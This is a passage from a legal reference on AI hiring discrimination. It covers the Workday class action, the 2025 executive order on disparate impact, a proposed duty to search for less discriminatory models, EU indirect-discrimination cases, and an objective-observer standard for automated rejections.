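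The ruling on privilege especially harms any procedure that depends on outside testing. A bias test is the best evidence of how a tool behaves, and a vendor may now be able to keep the results secret by having its lawyers run the test. A test run for the court by an independent expert would avoid this problem if the court could order the vendor to make the tool available.

*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that the applicants asked in September for permission to sue as a class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. The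 plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery contain no ages, and would not give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also compares the 112 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This is a fair reply to the claim that a long run of rejections proves the software is biased, because most applications fail anywhere. But it doesn't show whether older applicants fall further behind younger ones when the feature is on, which is the main question. Answering that requires applicants' ages, or a stand-in such as graduation year, which Judge Lin suggested in 2025 as a way to find people for the age group. She is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

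### The 2025 executive order

The federal government has reversed its position on disparate impact. The EEOC supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing algorithm guidance that it later deleted. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes.

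Agencies have largely complied. Besides planning to withdraw the four-fifths guidelines, the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects in programmes that receive its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from its credit rules, and the amended rules took effect in July 2026.

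A president cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and *Mobley* has continued. AARP, which represents older Americans, has filed a brief supporting the age claims, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. But private plaintiffs have lost the help of the EEOC, which, unlike a rejected applicant, can demand an employer's records while investigating a complaint, before anyone has sued.

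The order's central argument is that disparate-impact law treats unequal results as presumptively illegal and so pushes employers to balance their numbers by race. In the running example, an employer with only 168 interviews to give could be tempted to do this, because giving 11 of them to Black applicants instead of white ones would raise its impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.81. Those 11 white applicants would have lost their interviews because of race. Title VII separately forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different pass marks by race.

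In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against an employer caught between the two duties. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued, and won by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate impact before it may discard results because of race. Justice Antonin Scalia, concurring, doubted that disparate-impact law could be reconciled with equal protection.

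Supporters of the doctrine reply that a gap alone does not make an employer liable. The employer can keep a tool that demonstrably picks good workers if nobody can point to a fairer one that does as well. Supporters also argue that the doctrine applies to employers whose hidden motives nobody could prove, and Duke Power's conduct in 1965 is a good example. It covers cases with no discriminatory motive too, such as when a tool has learned from biased records.

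I find the worry that employers will balance their numbers most convincing for a small firm that cannot afford to show that its methods work. It is weaker for a vendor with thousands of customers, which has the data to test its product and can spread the cost. The worry also depends on how employers respond, and they can respond lawfully without moving individual applicants up or down the list.

### A duty to look for a fairer model

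That response is to look for a different model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues, proposes that companies in fields such as employment, housing and credit should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using a predictive system, and again while it is in use. The proposal rests on the fact that developers can usually build many models for the same problem that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Some will have smaller racial gaps than others, and a developer who never compares those gaps will choose between the models by accident.

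Limited data makes the choice wider still. Suppose that the employer judges a tool by how many of its 168 picks do well at interview, and that 70 per cent do. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 168) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. If the employer tried two tools in separate rounds of this size, one would have to beat the other by about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. An employer that rejects a fairer tool because it scored 69 per cent instead of 70 has therefore not shown that the fairer tool is worse.

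The proposal would shift the third-stage search for an alternative from the challenger to the developer. Finding one is nearly impossible for a challenger without the training data, but a developer can compare hundreds of versions while building the product. The developer can use race to test each version without including it in the model's inputs, so no applicant receives points for belonging to a group. That makes the search easier to defend than New Haven's decision, though a court hostile to any choice made with race in mind might still object.

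The duty would leave open how much accuracy a company must give up. Upstart, an American online lender, let a law firm examine its credit model for fairness under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found an alternative with smaller racial disparities, but Upstart objected that it was less accurate, and the project ended in 2024 without agreement on whether the alternative was good enough. The law would have to state how much loss of accuracy is acceptable or leave that to a judge. It would also need an exception to legal privilege, because otherwise a vendor could have its lawyers run the search, find a fairer model, keep selling the old one and refuse to disclose the comparison.

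### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law already nearly imposes this duty. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A practice is necessary only if nothing less harmful would achieve the aim. Once there is a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, who then has to address possible alternatives. In the United States, the challenger has to do this.

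The CJEU applied these rules to a Bulgarian electricity company in *CHEZ* (2015). In a mostly Roma district, the company had mounted electricity meters six or seven metres up, where residents could not read them, while meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. It said that people in the district tampered with meters, but relied largely on the claim that this was common knowledge. A local shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the CJEU held that she could bring a claim because the practice disadvantaged her along with her neighbours. The CJEU left the final ruling to a Bulgarian court but indicated that the company would have to produce evidence of tampering and show that no milder measure would work. A vendor that defends an AI model by saying it predicts accurately would face similar demands.

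The shifted burden has also helped people challenge software. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that the program monitoring her online exams could not detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not binding, found that her experience, together with research on face detection, was enough to presume discrimination. The university then had to produce records of how the program had worked. The institute concluded from these records in 2023 that the program had not disadvantaged her, but it criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

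She lost on the main point, but within about a year she got an answer based on data she did not have to obtain herself. Mobley has waited more than three years for such an answer. A hiring case might go less smoothly, because many European employers do not record applicants' ethnicity and privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Danfoss* and *Meister* showed that claimants can sometimes use an employer's secrecy against it, but they still need something that points to discrimination.

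### An objective observer for automated decisions

Washington's and California's jury reforms suggest a middle course, in which the judge reviews a single decision, as under *Batson*, without asking what anyone intended. Serra proposes an objective standard for lawyers who choose jurors with software. The hiring version below is original to this reference.

A judge would ask whether an objective observer could view race as a factor in the rejection. The observer would know that software trained on past decisions can pick up race from details that look neutral. The judge would consider any gap between groups, any paired test, whether the stated reason counted equally against everyone, and whether the employer had kept the records needed to check. If an objective observer could view race as a factor, the employer would have to reconsider the application, using someone who had not seen the score.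 The employer would pay no damages, and the judge would not find that anyone had discriminated.

Some reasons would be presumptively invalid, as in the jury rules, and the employer could rescue them with evidence:

| Stated reason | Why a judge should be suspicious | What would rescue it |
|---|---|---|
| A low score or poor "fit" | Nobody can test it | The factors behind the score, and their weight |
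| A break in employment | It can stand for illness, childcare or prison | Evidence that breaks predict worse work in this job and that the tool counts them equally |
| Postcode | Many neighbourhoods are segregated | A real need to live nearby, such as emergency duty |
| College attended | It can reveal race or religion | A required course that few colleges teach |
| Accent or expression in a recorded interview | Software may read some groups less accurately | Human assessment of a skill that the job needs |
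| Resemblance to current staff | It repeats past hiring | Evidence that the shared skill matters to the work |

Under this rule, the challenger with the two-year break would get a fresh decision even if the manager had honestly believed the tool's explanation. In the hypothetical test described earlier, the break counted against her far more under a Black-sounding name than under a white-sounding one, so the employer could not show that it counted equally. An applicant to a small employer could also use the rule, without statistics on other applicants.

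Over-deterrence is a serious objection, because "could view" is a low threshold. The employer in the running example rejected 832 people. If all of them won a fresh 20-minute review, the reviews would take about 277 hours, and the employer might drop the tool and go back to human screening. That could make matters worse, since human recruiters can also favour white-sounding names. California's threshold of a "substantial likelihood" would reduce the burden, as would letting one sound test of a tool count in every case about the same version.

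Employers might also balance their numbers to avoid looking suspicious. A judge could discourage this by requiring, in addition to a gap, some evidence about the challenger's own application, such as a rerun or a presumptively invalid reason. This would only partly help, because an employer that can't predict which rejections will lead to complaints may still find it cheaper to move 11 interviews than to investigate its tool.

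It is harder to decide what to tell the observer about AI than about juries. Washington could tell its observer that lawyers have long kept minority citizens off juries, because the record is clear. But tests of recent language models have mostly found no bias based on names, or small biases in favour of women and minority applicants. An observer told to expect bias against Black applicants would be wrong about some of these models, and would not help a white man whom one of them had marked down. The instruction should therefore say that a model may use race without anyone intending it, and leave the observer to judge from evidence about the particular tool which group it favours.
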